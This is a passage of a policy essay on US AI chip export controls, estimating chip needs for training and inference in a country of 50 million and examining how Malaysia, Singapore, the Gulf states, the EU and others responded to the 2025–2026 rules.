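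Training and inference strain different parts of a data centre. In inference, a chip processes the whole prompt at once but generates the answer one token at a time, fetching parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic does. Training keeps the arithmetic units busier and requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly over a very fast network. A cluster built for training can also serve customers well, but one built cheaply for inference, with slow links between groups of chips, would train a large model poorly.

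American thresholds take little account of memory bandwidth, because total processing performance (TPP) measures only arithmetic. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but about 40 percent more memory bandwidth, so a country that filled its cap with H200s could serve noticeably more people than it could with H100s.

Newer training methods also contain a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to write many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Because of this inference, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes chips reach only 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in earlier stages of training.

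### How much compute goes into building frontier models

In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Inference was about 31 percent of the total. By 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic still spent more on R&D compute that year ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion). The market analyst Futurum estimates that inference spending overtook training spending across a wider market in 2025.

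Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together used probably less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they all put 50 to 60 percent of their share into R&D, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, building frontier models takes less than 30 percent of the world's total. This excludes Chinese and smaller developers, but even with a generous allowance for them, most AI chips would be used for something else.

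An owner can switch chips between ordinary uses and frontier training in an afternoon. This is the best reason to limit large stocks of chips, whatever their owners say they are for.

### What each kind of limit catches

A per-chip limit, such as the American threshold of 4,800 TPP (total processing performance), applies equally to an H100 in a radiology department and one in a cluster of 50,000. It can also miss a large cluster of chips that fall just below the threshold.

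A limit based on cluster size spares the radiologists but applies to anyone who gathers many chips in one place, including a company that only runs models to answer customers' questions. The limit of November 2026 on services to companies from arms-embargoed countries works this way. The Bureau intends it to cover "training or running" advanced models, so it was not meant to spare inference. In practice it may still hamper training more, because only linked sites count together, and a customer-service company could use unconnected sites more easily than a developer could split a training run across them.

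A limit on the size of training runs would leave inference unrestricted, but enforcing it requires someone to observe what the chips are doing. Such a limit also misses much of a developer's work, because final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute and experiments take much of the rest. The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft also restricts some research, because better methods can improve a model without a bigger run. The AI Diffusion Rule used a far higher figure for the frontier, 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), written for the Washington think tank CSIS.

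These limits use different units, but they can be roughly converted. If an owner puts all its permitted chips in one cluster and runs them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, each H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster, draft agreement | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| Service to companies from embargoed countries, November 2026 | 760 | 38 days | 10 years |
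| Small-order exemption, one year's purchases | 1,700 | 17 days | 5 years |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 14 hours | 2 months |
| One nationally validated operator, 2027 | 320,000 | 2 hours | 9 days |

The small-order exemption works well at separating ordinary uses from frontier training. A buyer with 1,700 chips would need about five years for a frontier training run, and the result would be obsolete by then, but 1,700 chips are plenty for a hospital. The exemption works less well for pooled use. If 100 hospitals shared a public data centre with 3,000 chips, its owner would count as one buyer and exceed the exemption, even though each hospital could buy 30 chips separately without exceeding it.

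The national cap is harder to defend as a limit on frontier training. A country that put its whole allocation in one place could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, while one that spread the same chips among banks and universities would use up the cap without training anything large. The cap makes more sense as a limit on how many chips could be diverted.

The Bureau set allocations for nationally validated operators about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need, which is why they rise so steeply, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. This is a sensible way to limit training, but a government cannot use the number of chips needed for training to estimate how many its population needs for everyday use.

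The draft agreement is much stricter about training than the American rules, but it explicitly protects the use of existing models. Its monitoring would cover ordinary research. A university would need approval to train the 7-billion-parameter model described above, which it might build for a national language. Any group with 17 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility, even if it only ran others' models. The ban would also have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

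### Chips for a country of 50 million people

Suppose 50 million people each have AI models write 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words, including any reasoning that the user never sees. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the country needs

50,000,000 × 20,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 11.6 million tokens a second.

If one chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, about 5,800 chips are enough. At a million tokens a day, the country needs about 290,000.

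The figure of 2,000 looks optimistic for a large model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, or a model like it, a large Chinese open-weight model. The rate depends mostly on how much text each request contains. That is 25 to 1,000 tokens a second for each of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some of those chips were not yet running.

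| Tokens per chip per second | Chips needed at 20,000 tokens a day | Chips needed at 1,000,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,800 | 290,000 |
| 1,000 (short requests) | 11,600 | 579,000 |
| 25 (very long requests) | 463,000 | 23 million |

At 20,000 tokens a day, the country would stay well within the 50,000-chip cap if requests were short, but would need nine times that many chips if they were very long. The figure in the bottom right corner exceeds the world's stock of chips, so no country of this size could use AI that heavily today, even without export controls.

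Actual use suggests a more realistic figure within this wide range. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, used roughly half its compute for inference, and served around one billion users. That is one chip for about 1,150 users. At the same ratio, 50 million people would need

50,000,000 ÷ 1,150 ≈ 43,500 chips,

just under the cap. Epoch AI's margin of error for OpenAI's fleet would put the answer anywhere from 31,000 to 55,000. The ratio includes business customers who use far more than the average person, but it leaves out other companies' models. By this measure, the cap would have covered the chatbot use of a country like Kenya or Colombia as it stood in late 2025. Brazil, with more than four times as many people, would have needed about 185,000 chips, and India well over a million. American cloud companies and validated operators could have supplied the difference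 outside the cap.

### What agents add

People are also asking AI to do longer jobs. An AI agent that fixes a program reads files, runs tests and tries again, and each step adds to the text it must process. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test that replays real coding sessions, a single session grows beyond 100,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how the chip research firm rebuilt its own hardware test in August 2026 around agents' coding work. The earlier test used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

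Some of this text takes less computing than the rest. The hardware stores its work on earlier steps and processes only what is new, so a million tokens of agent traffic may include only 100,000 tokens of newly written text. For 50 million people, that would still take about 58,000 chips at 1,000 tokens a second each, and considerably more at the slower rates typical of long sessions. A few years ago only a developer would have used this much, but an accountant whose agent reconciles invoices could now do so without building a model or doing anything near the frontier.

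More efficient chips and models offset part of the increase in demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute did nearly 1.8 times as much. The cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 13,200 of the newer GB300s, but these have the same total processing performance, so Harithas's warning about the smaller number exaggerates the loss. The cap becomes tighter only if demand grows faster than the efficiency of chips and models. Demand for agents probably will, at least for a few years, because someone who used to ask ten questions a day can leave several agents running all night.

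### Renting a model instead of buying chips

A country can use AI models without owning chips if the models run in somebody else's data centre. For most office work, teaching and translation, this is adequate and usually cheaper, because a shared chip rarely sits idle. Remote access is less useful to a university that wants to study or rebuild a model, since companies don't usually give customers the parameters. Access can also be withdrawn, as it was for foreign users of two American models in June 2026.

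On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all non-US nationals. The government did not publish the Commerce order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, according to Anthropic, the order cited "national security authorities".

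Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The withdrawal lasted until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent standard for using it.

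The June 2026 order overturned an assumption behind the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025 the Bureau had reassured other countries that they could keep using even the most advanced models through applications and online interfaces. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the Bureau's settled view at that time was that a foreigner who used software on an American server, without being able to download it, received no export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented application of export law because it covered merely using a model.

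The interruption covered only two models and lasted 19 days, and a hospital could have switched to an older model or another company's. But switching takes time when staff have tested and approved only one model for a medical task. The order also made no distinction between allies and other countries, so a Japanese bank lost access along with a Brazilian one. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites a technology industry source who said global customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI. The industry has an interest in saying so, but a buyer who had read the Bureau's assurance in 2025 would have good reason to agree.

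### Models that nobody can recall

Once a hospital has its own copy of an open-weight model, no foreign government can switch it off. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict these models, and Harithas expected capped countries to turn to them as an "escape hatch", which would benefit China, their most prolific developer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

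Last year's best model is usually good enough for summarising medical notes or answering questions about a tax form. A year's delay matters more in cyber-defence, where an attacker may be using this year's model. Open-weight models free a country from depending on the developer's permission, but they still need chips to run on. A clinic can manage with a graphics card, but the chip estimates for 50 million people already assumed an open-weight model, so using one doesn't reduce the number of chips a country needs.

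### Which users are spared

Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule were right that it would have spared a hospital with eight H100s, a university adapting an existing model and a firm subscribing to an American service, apart from some paperwork. It would not have spared a locally owned service for a large population, or a public data centre shared by many institutions, unless its operator won separate approval. The same goes for a company that wanted to train a large model of its own, which is a common goal for technology firms, though not an ordinary use.

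The rule now in force is more lenient for most countries but harsher for small buyers in Brazil and the other four listed countries. The Bureau's summary of the licence requirement for these five countries mentions no exemption for small orders, so a hospital in São Paulo that orders eight chips needs a licence. It would not have needed one under the abandoned rule, which critics attacked as too broad. The requirement applies regardless of the size of a training run, so the defenders' claim does not describe it.

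### Could a narrower rule be enforced?

An exemption for small orders would be the easiest change because the Bureau has already designed one. Under the 2025 version, each buyer had to certify that it was within the annual limit, and the seller had to report shipments above 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. Smugglers could split a large order among shell companies, but a limit of 200 chips per buyer would make splitting orders far less profitable and still be enough for nearly every hospital and university department.

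Exempting particular uses is harder, though the Bureau has done this too, by excluding commercial recommender systems from its limit on data-centre services. An operator that can tell when its chips are used to recommend videos can presumably also tell when they are used to analyse X-rays, but proving this to an outsider is difficult. Conventional training produces heavy, regular traffic between thousands of chips, while traffic from serving customers rises and falls with the working day. These patterns are becoming less reliable as evidence, because a reinforcement learning run can look much like a busy chatbot while the model is generating attempts at a task.

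Enforcing a limit on training runs would be even more demanding. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then switch to tamper-resistant monitoring in the hardware once that monitoring exists. Governments might accept this for a few dozen very large sites, but it would be out of proportion for a hospital's server room.

For the five listed countries, none of this monitoring would address the Bureau's stated worry, which is diversion, because a chip can be smuggled whether it was bought for training or inference. A small-order exemption would need only occasional checks that the chips were still in the hospital, which is much simpler than checking what they compute.

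## How restricted countries have responded

Governments that face American chip restrictions have protested, bargained, helped to enforce the rules, looked for other suppliers and built more computing capacity at home. This conduct is the best available evidence of whether they accept the restrictions, but it is easy to misread, because a government that tells its companies to obey a rule may consent to it or may only be complying out of fear.

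A government that stops complaining once it receives the chips was probably objecting to its own access or rank, while one that continues more likely objects to the rule itself or to who made it.

| Response | What it suggests about acceptance | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | The government rejects some part of the rule | It may object only to its own place in the ranking |
| Bargaining | It will live with the rule at a price | It may have no other way to get chips |
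| Compliance | Refusing would cost it more than obeying | It may also agree with the rule |
| Turning to other suppliers | It doubts that American supply will last | Buyers also switch for a lower price |
| Building at home | It wants to depend less on foreigners | Most home-built data centres still use American chips |

### Complaints about rank and quantity in 2025

The European Commission responded to the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, the day Washington announced it. In a joint statement, the commissioners for technology and trade, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned that the rule limited chip sales to some member states and their companies. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration, but this had not changed the outcome. They argued that the EU belonged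 among the trusted buyers, and did not dispute that the United States may control chips.

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also criticised the cap, and his government asked the Commission for help. Poland is a NATO ally that buys American tanks and fighter aircraft, yet the rule ranked it below neighbouring Germany. In February 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk met senior executives from Google and Microsoft in Warsaw, and Microsoft announced that it would invest about $700 million in Poland. American companies with the Bureau's approval could have built data centres there without using up the Polish allocation, so courting their investment was also a sensible precaution against the cap.

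Switzerland's economics ministry raised the matter with the US government. The rule had placed Germany, France and Italy in the top tier but not Switzerland, whose national supercomputer, Alps, contains more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. A second machine five times as large would have used up the country's three-year allocation. In Israel, where Nvidia has its largest development centre outside the United States, public complaints came largely from the technology industry and were also about the country's tier. Israel has since joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology, which suggests that it does not oppose controls in general.

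India had more reason to object to the quantity, since it would have received the same allocation as Estonia. Its government protested little and instead negotiated while buying chips. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited President Trump in February 2025, the two promised to work together on access to AI processors and on the protections needed for them. Two weeks before the visit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced that private companies would supply more than 18,000 AI chips for shared national use.

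Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, was more concerned with enforcement. In March 2025 he told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that this was harder than it sounded. Malaysia introduced its export permits for American AI chips that July. In an October trade agreement with the United States, it also promised to cooperate with American export controls. The Bureau still added Malaysia to the licensing list a year later.

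Most of these protests became moot when the Bureau abandoned the caps in May 2025. That August, the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s at $31,000 each, and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. However, the statement was part of a trade deal that the EU had reached under the threat of higher tariffs. It shows that the EU can accept American security conditions, but not that it would have chosen them freely.

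### The Gulf states made their own deals

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule would also have capped how many they could import. Both countries responded mainly by bargaining. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

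On 13 May 2025, the day the Bureau announced it would drop the caps, President Trump arrived in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new state-backed AI company, starting with 18,000 chips. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of data centres that would eventually draw five gigawatts. According to the White House, the Emirates would bring their security rules closer to American ones and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

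The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements had suggested. G42's share would have been 100,000 chips a year, but the Commerce Department's first large authorisation for the company, in November 2025, covered the equivalent of 35,000.

These deals are good evidence that rich governments will accept security conditions in return for a large supply of compute, but much weaker evidence that the Gulf states accept the American system as a whole, because each negotiated terms for itself. With its own special arrangement, the UAE has little reason to ask whether the general rule treats Kenya fairly. Kenya could not make the same offer, since $600 billion is several times its annual economic output.

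### Malaysia obeys and objects

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the November 2026 rule. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of the year, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Lenders reacted before the rule appeared. On 13 November, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

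The Malaysian government had also begun to prepare, and four days before the Bureau issued the rule it was considering a law to let officials monitor data centres and their chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that the rule would give investors "clear direction". But he said Malaysia had received no evidence for the accusation behind the rule, that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally, and he wanted names and shipping documents before acting.

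Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari was also seeking details from the US embassy and trade officials about licensing and services to third parties. He planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once the US government had officially explained the requirements. A government that still has to ask what a rule means cannot have consented to it in advance, even if it is willing to enforce it.

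On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Malaysia's trade ministry told operators not to host the seven companies, rent them space or provide them with services. A week later, Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked in parliament how Malaysia could enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". His question was fair, because Malaysia's own permits cover chips leaving the country, and customs officers would struggle to notice that a server was missing if they didn't know it had arrived.

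The reasons officials gave suggest that they were complying with the rule without necessarily accepting it as legitimate. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth RM233 billion. Johari played down the effect of the restrictions, saying they covered only the most advanced American chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026). Neither reason implies that Washington had the right to make the rule. Malaysia appears to share one of Washington's aims, however, since its trade ministry has repeatedly said that it won't let the country become a route around export controls.

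### What Anwar says he accepted

Anwar's account of the American demand does not match the published rule. He told parliament on 1 December that the United States required chips made in Malaysia by American companies to be exported only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he was prepared to accept this for American companies but not for companies from China or elsewhere. He wanted those companies to remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

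He had described a milder condition in an interview published a week earlier. He said it was "fair" for Washington to forbid an American company to export to China, because that was a matter between the company and its government. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) adds that he gave the interview before meeting Xi Jinping at a summit in November, so he may not yet have seen the final rule.

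The published rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and limits the computing power that data centres there may provide to Chinese companies. It does not require chips made in Malaysia to go only to the United States. Anwar would accept conditions on American companies but refuse them for others, whereas the licence requirement exempts buyers with an American parent and applies to Malaysian, Chinese and Japanese buyers.

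One possible explanation is that Anwar was describing a separate condition that came from trade negotiations, since he referred to existing agreements and to talks with Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Another is that he confused exports from Malaysia with exports to it. In either case, his willingness to accept the condition he described is not evidence that Malaysia accepts the rule in force. If he applied his principle strictly, he would have to reject a licence requirement that his trade minister has told companies to obey.

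Malaysia's position was still unsettled in December. Ariffin (2026) reported in *US chip curbs* that the government wanted further clarification before implementing the controls. On 6 December Prime Minister Anwar sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects, saying that tens of thousands of workers could be affected and that "we are still negotiating". He had discussed the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped that ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, would adopt a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he found the situation quite worrying but under control for now. A joint position could help because Washington would find it harder to play four neighbours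 off against one another, although none of them would gain a vote on the rule.

### Four quieter responses

Singapore's first concern was its reputation. In a statement on the day of the rule, quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), the government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. When the digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke to the US deputy secretary of state, she sought better terms rather than arguing against controls, asking how the two countries could "facilitate trusted access" to AI infrastructure.

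*S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered, in return, to help the United States check how companies used advanced chips in Singapore. Wong had less at stake than Anwar. According to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026), he said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, and he expected the effects to be manageable. He may therefore have been calm because Singapore stood to lose little, rather than because he agreed with the restrictions.

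Washington has so far praised this approach but kept Singapore on the licensing list. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, commended Singapore's cooperation and said the country could shape a standard for trusted AI data centres, according to *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (AsiaOne, 2026). Singapore may have had some influence before it was listed, however. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off listing Singapore several times, until his department came under criticism.

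Thailand came closest to endorsing the purpose of the rule, though a government can support that purpose and still think its own country should not be on the restricted list. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said the country was "prepared" and did not want to become a hub for re-exporting American chips to China, so it would examine companies more closely, especially data centres.

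Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects. Earlier in 2026, during an inquiry requested by the FBI, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks missing their AI chips. The raid gives Washington a better reason to watch Indonesia than any the Bureau published with the rule. It also means that Indonesia, like Malaysia and Singapore, was already helping with enforcement before the United States listed it, which these governments will consider when deciding how much to cooperate in future.

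Brazil has said little so far. On 17 November, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government was assessing the effects of the US rule on chip shipments, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). That day, Vargas (2026), in *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil*, could not confirm when the rule would take effect. The rule took effect two days later.

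Brazil's 2024 national AI plan includes a public project that is clearly exposed to the rule, a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world. For comparison, Germany's JUPITER, which ranked fourth in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If Brazil builds its machine with American chips, the supplier will need a licence, since a Brazilian public institution has no American parent. The government has not said whether the rule is rightful, possibly because it is still working out consequences like this one.

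### Huawei servers and home-built computing

Malaysia briefly seemed to turn to China in May 2025. Its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explaining why, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one. A week earlier, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. The timing suggests that American pressure contributed to the withdrawal, though nobody has confirmed this. If it did, the lack of large orders for Chinese chips from restricted countries is weak evidence that they buy American chips willingly.

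Building at home has been more popular, but so far it has changed the ownership of data centres more than the source of their chips. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Poland and the Baltic states later proposed to build one together. These projects would probably run on American chips, which is one reason the EU could promise to buy $40 billion of them. In August 2025 a Malaysian company, SkyeChip, presented the country's first home-designed AI processor, but it was for small devices rather than data centres.

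Building data centres is weak evidence of protest against the restrictions, because governments also build them for jobs, prestige and control over their own data, and many of the plans are older than the restrictions. A country that wanted independence from American controls would have to replace the chips they cover, and only China is attempting that on a large scale.

### When access settled the matter

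Several disputes ended once the objectors gained access. The European Commission and Poland stopped protesting against the caps after they were dropped, and the Gulf states accepted their deals. Similarly, in 2008 India welcomed its own exemption from nuclear trade restrictions, although the restrictions on others remained. Each seems to have objected mainly to its own treatment, which a supplier can fix without changing how it makes rules.

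China is the clearest case of a country that kept objecting after it regained access to chips. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed sales to resume, apparently to depend less on American suppliers. Malaysia may prove to be another such case. American-owned companies can still fill data centres there without a licence, but Anwar's stated concern is who may invest in Malaysia, which more chips would not address.

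In a benefit-sharing bargain, a guaranteed supply of compute might satisfy a government that complains of being capped. But one that objects to Washington deciding alone would also want a say in the rules, as non-aligned countries do in their older dispute over nuclear exports.

Public statements are a poor guide to which kind of government one is dealing with. A minister whose country's companies have licence applications pending has good reason to be polite to the office that decides them. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where people misstate what they want because telling the truth would hurt them. A leader may also sound more defiant in parliament than in a private meeting with American officials. India's reasons for rejecting the NPT in 1968 became clear only when historians could read the internal notes.

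The evidence also comes from an early stage. The five listed countries had been subject to the licence requirement for less than three weeks when Anwar sent out his ministers, and none had yet had to decide whether to keep cooperating after a licence was refused. Malaysia's conduct if the United States took it off the list would be even more revealing. If it kept checking for smuggled chips just as carefully, fear of American penalties would no longer be an obvious explanation.

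## Whether the reason given for controls changes their acceptance

A Malaysian company waits just as long for a licence whether the United States wants to protect its lead over China or to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system. Malaysians may still cooperate more willingly with the second aim, because they share the danger but gain little from an American lead. But they would have to believe that safety was the real aim, and they can judge that only by what the United States sells, whom it exempts and what limits it accepts itself.

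### Do American decisions match the stated aims?

Buchanan and Keohane's integrity test starts from an institution's stated aims, and the stated aims of the American controls are mostly national. In its January 2026 rule on H200s, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". With its November rule, it sought to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten American security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He praised it for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and, in the same sentence, for helping to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

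Officials have defended sales to China as a way of staying ahead. The Bureau argued that its conditions would keep China's computing capacity below America's. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said of the weaker H20 chip that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Both arguments fit the aim of keeping a lead, if the tactic works. The sales make little sense as a safety measure, because the Bureau's conditions require a Chinese buyer to screen its customers and secure its site, but not to test its models for dangerous abilities or limit what it trains.

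The 25 percent tariff is harder to explain on security grounds. When President Trump announced the H200 policy in December 2025, he wrote that it would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers". The following month he imposed the tariff under a law on imports that threaten national security, citing American dependence on foreign-made chips. But he exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff falls largely on chips passing through the United States to China. Taxing these chips does little to reduce American dependence on imports.

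A simpler explanation is that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips had to enter the country before the government could collect anything. The testing requirement fits this explanation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American laboratory needs to test only a sample of each batch, but the whole batch has to pass through the United States.

The sums are small for a government. If 200,000 H200s went to China at about $31,000 each, the tariff would bring in

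0.25 × 200,000 × $31,000 = $1.55 billion,

or about 0.03 percent of annual federal revenue. That is probably too little to have driven the policy. But it lets a Malaysian official ask why a security risk becomes tolerable once somebody pays a quarter of the price to the US Treasury.

The US government has admitted using chips in trade talks. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it agreed to let sales resume, which Lutnick said was part of a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip". The trade is defensible, since American arms makers need the magnets and the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product. But other governments could conclude that Washington cared less about the danger it described in April than about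 a supply of magnets. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a "geopolitical prize", and says Washington's policy changes make it hard for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives no reason in the rule's summary for exempting American-owned buyers in the five listed countries, though it does set a reporting condition. Its press release mentions a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". That would explain favouring American sellers but not American buyers, because a Brazilian hospital that buys Nvidia chips also adopts American technology. Legal power over American parent companies is a better explanation, though it does not show why other companies lost the security-based routes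 they once had.

The United Arab Emirates received a different kind of exemption. On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a more trusted export group and gave its government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips. The Bureau said this was consistent with the two governments' May 2025 AI agreement. Four months later, it put Singapore on the licensing list. The Emirates may have earned their new status with better security, but they had also promised to finance data centres in the United States, and an outsider cannot tell which counted for more.

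These decisions mostly fit a government trying to stay ahead of China, limit diversion and help its own companies. They would be very strange if the government's main concern were that anyone anywhere might lose control of an AI system.

### What the suppliers have limited at home

A government that slows its own AI developers gives better evidence of a safety motive than anything it could write in an export rule, because a country that only wants a lead has no reason to slow them.

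The nuclear precedent sets a fairly low standard. Article VI of the NPT contains no deadline for disarmament and no limit on warheads. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Non-nuclear states have complained about slow disarmament for decades, but most have stayed in the NPT.

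For AI, the main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported the rapid construction of data centres, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due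 by 31 January 2027.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. They proposed that laboratories agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten scores 10.

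Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The two companies agree that a shared measure would be useful, but have not settled on one or on a limit.

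None of this yet amounts to reciprocity. Audits may well prevent accidents, which would benefit people in Brazil. But the reported terms of the accord do not limit the size of a training run or give other governments a way to check compliance, and OpenAI's limits are a proposal among companies. Article VI requires only serious negotiation. The United States could meet that standard fairly easily by opening talks with other governments on limits to frontier training that would bind its own developers.

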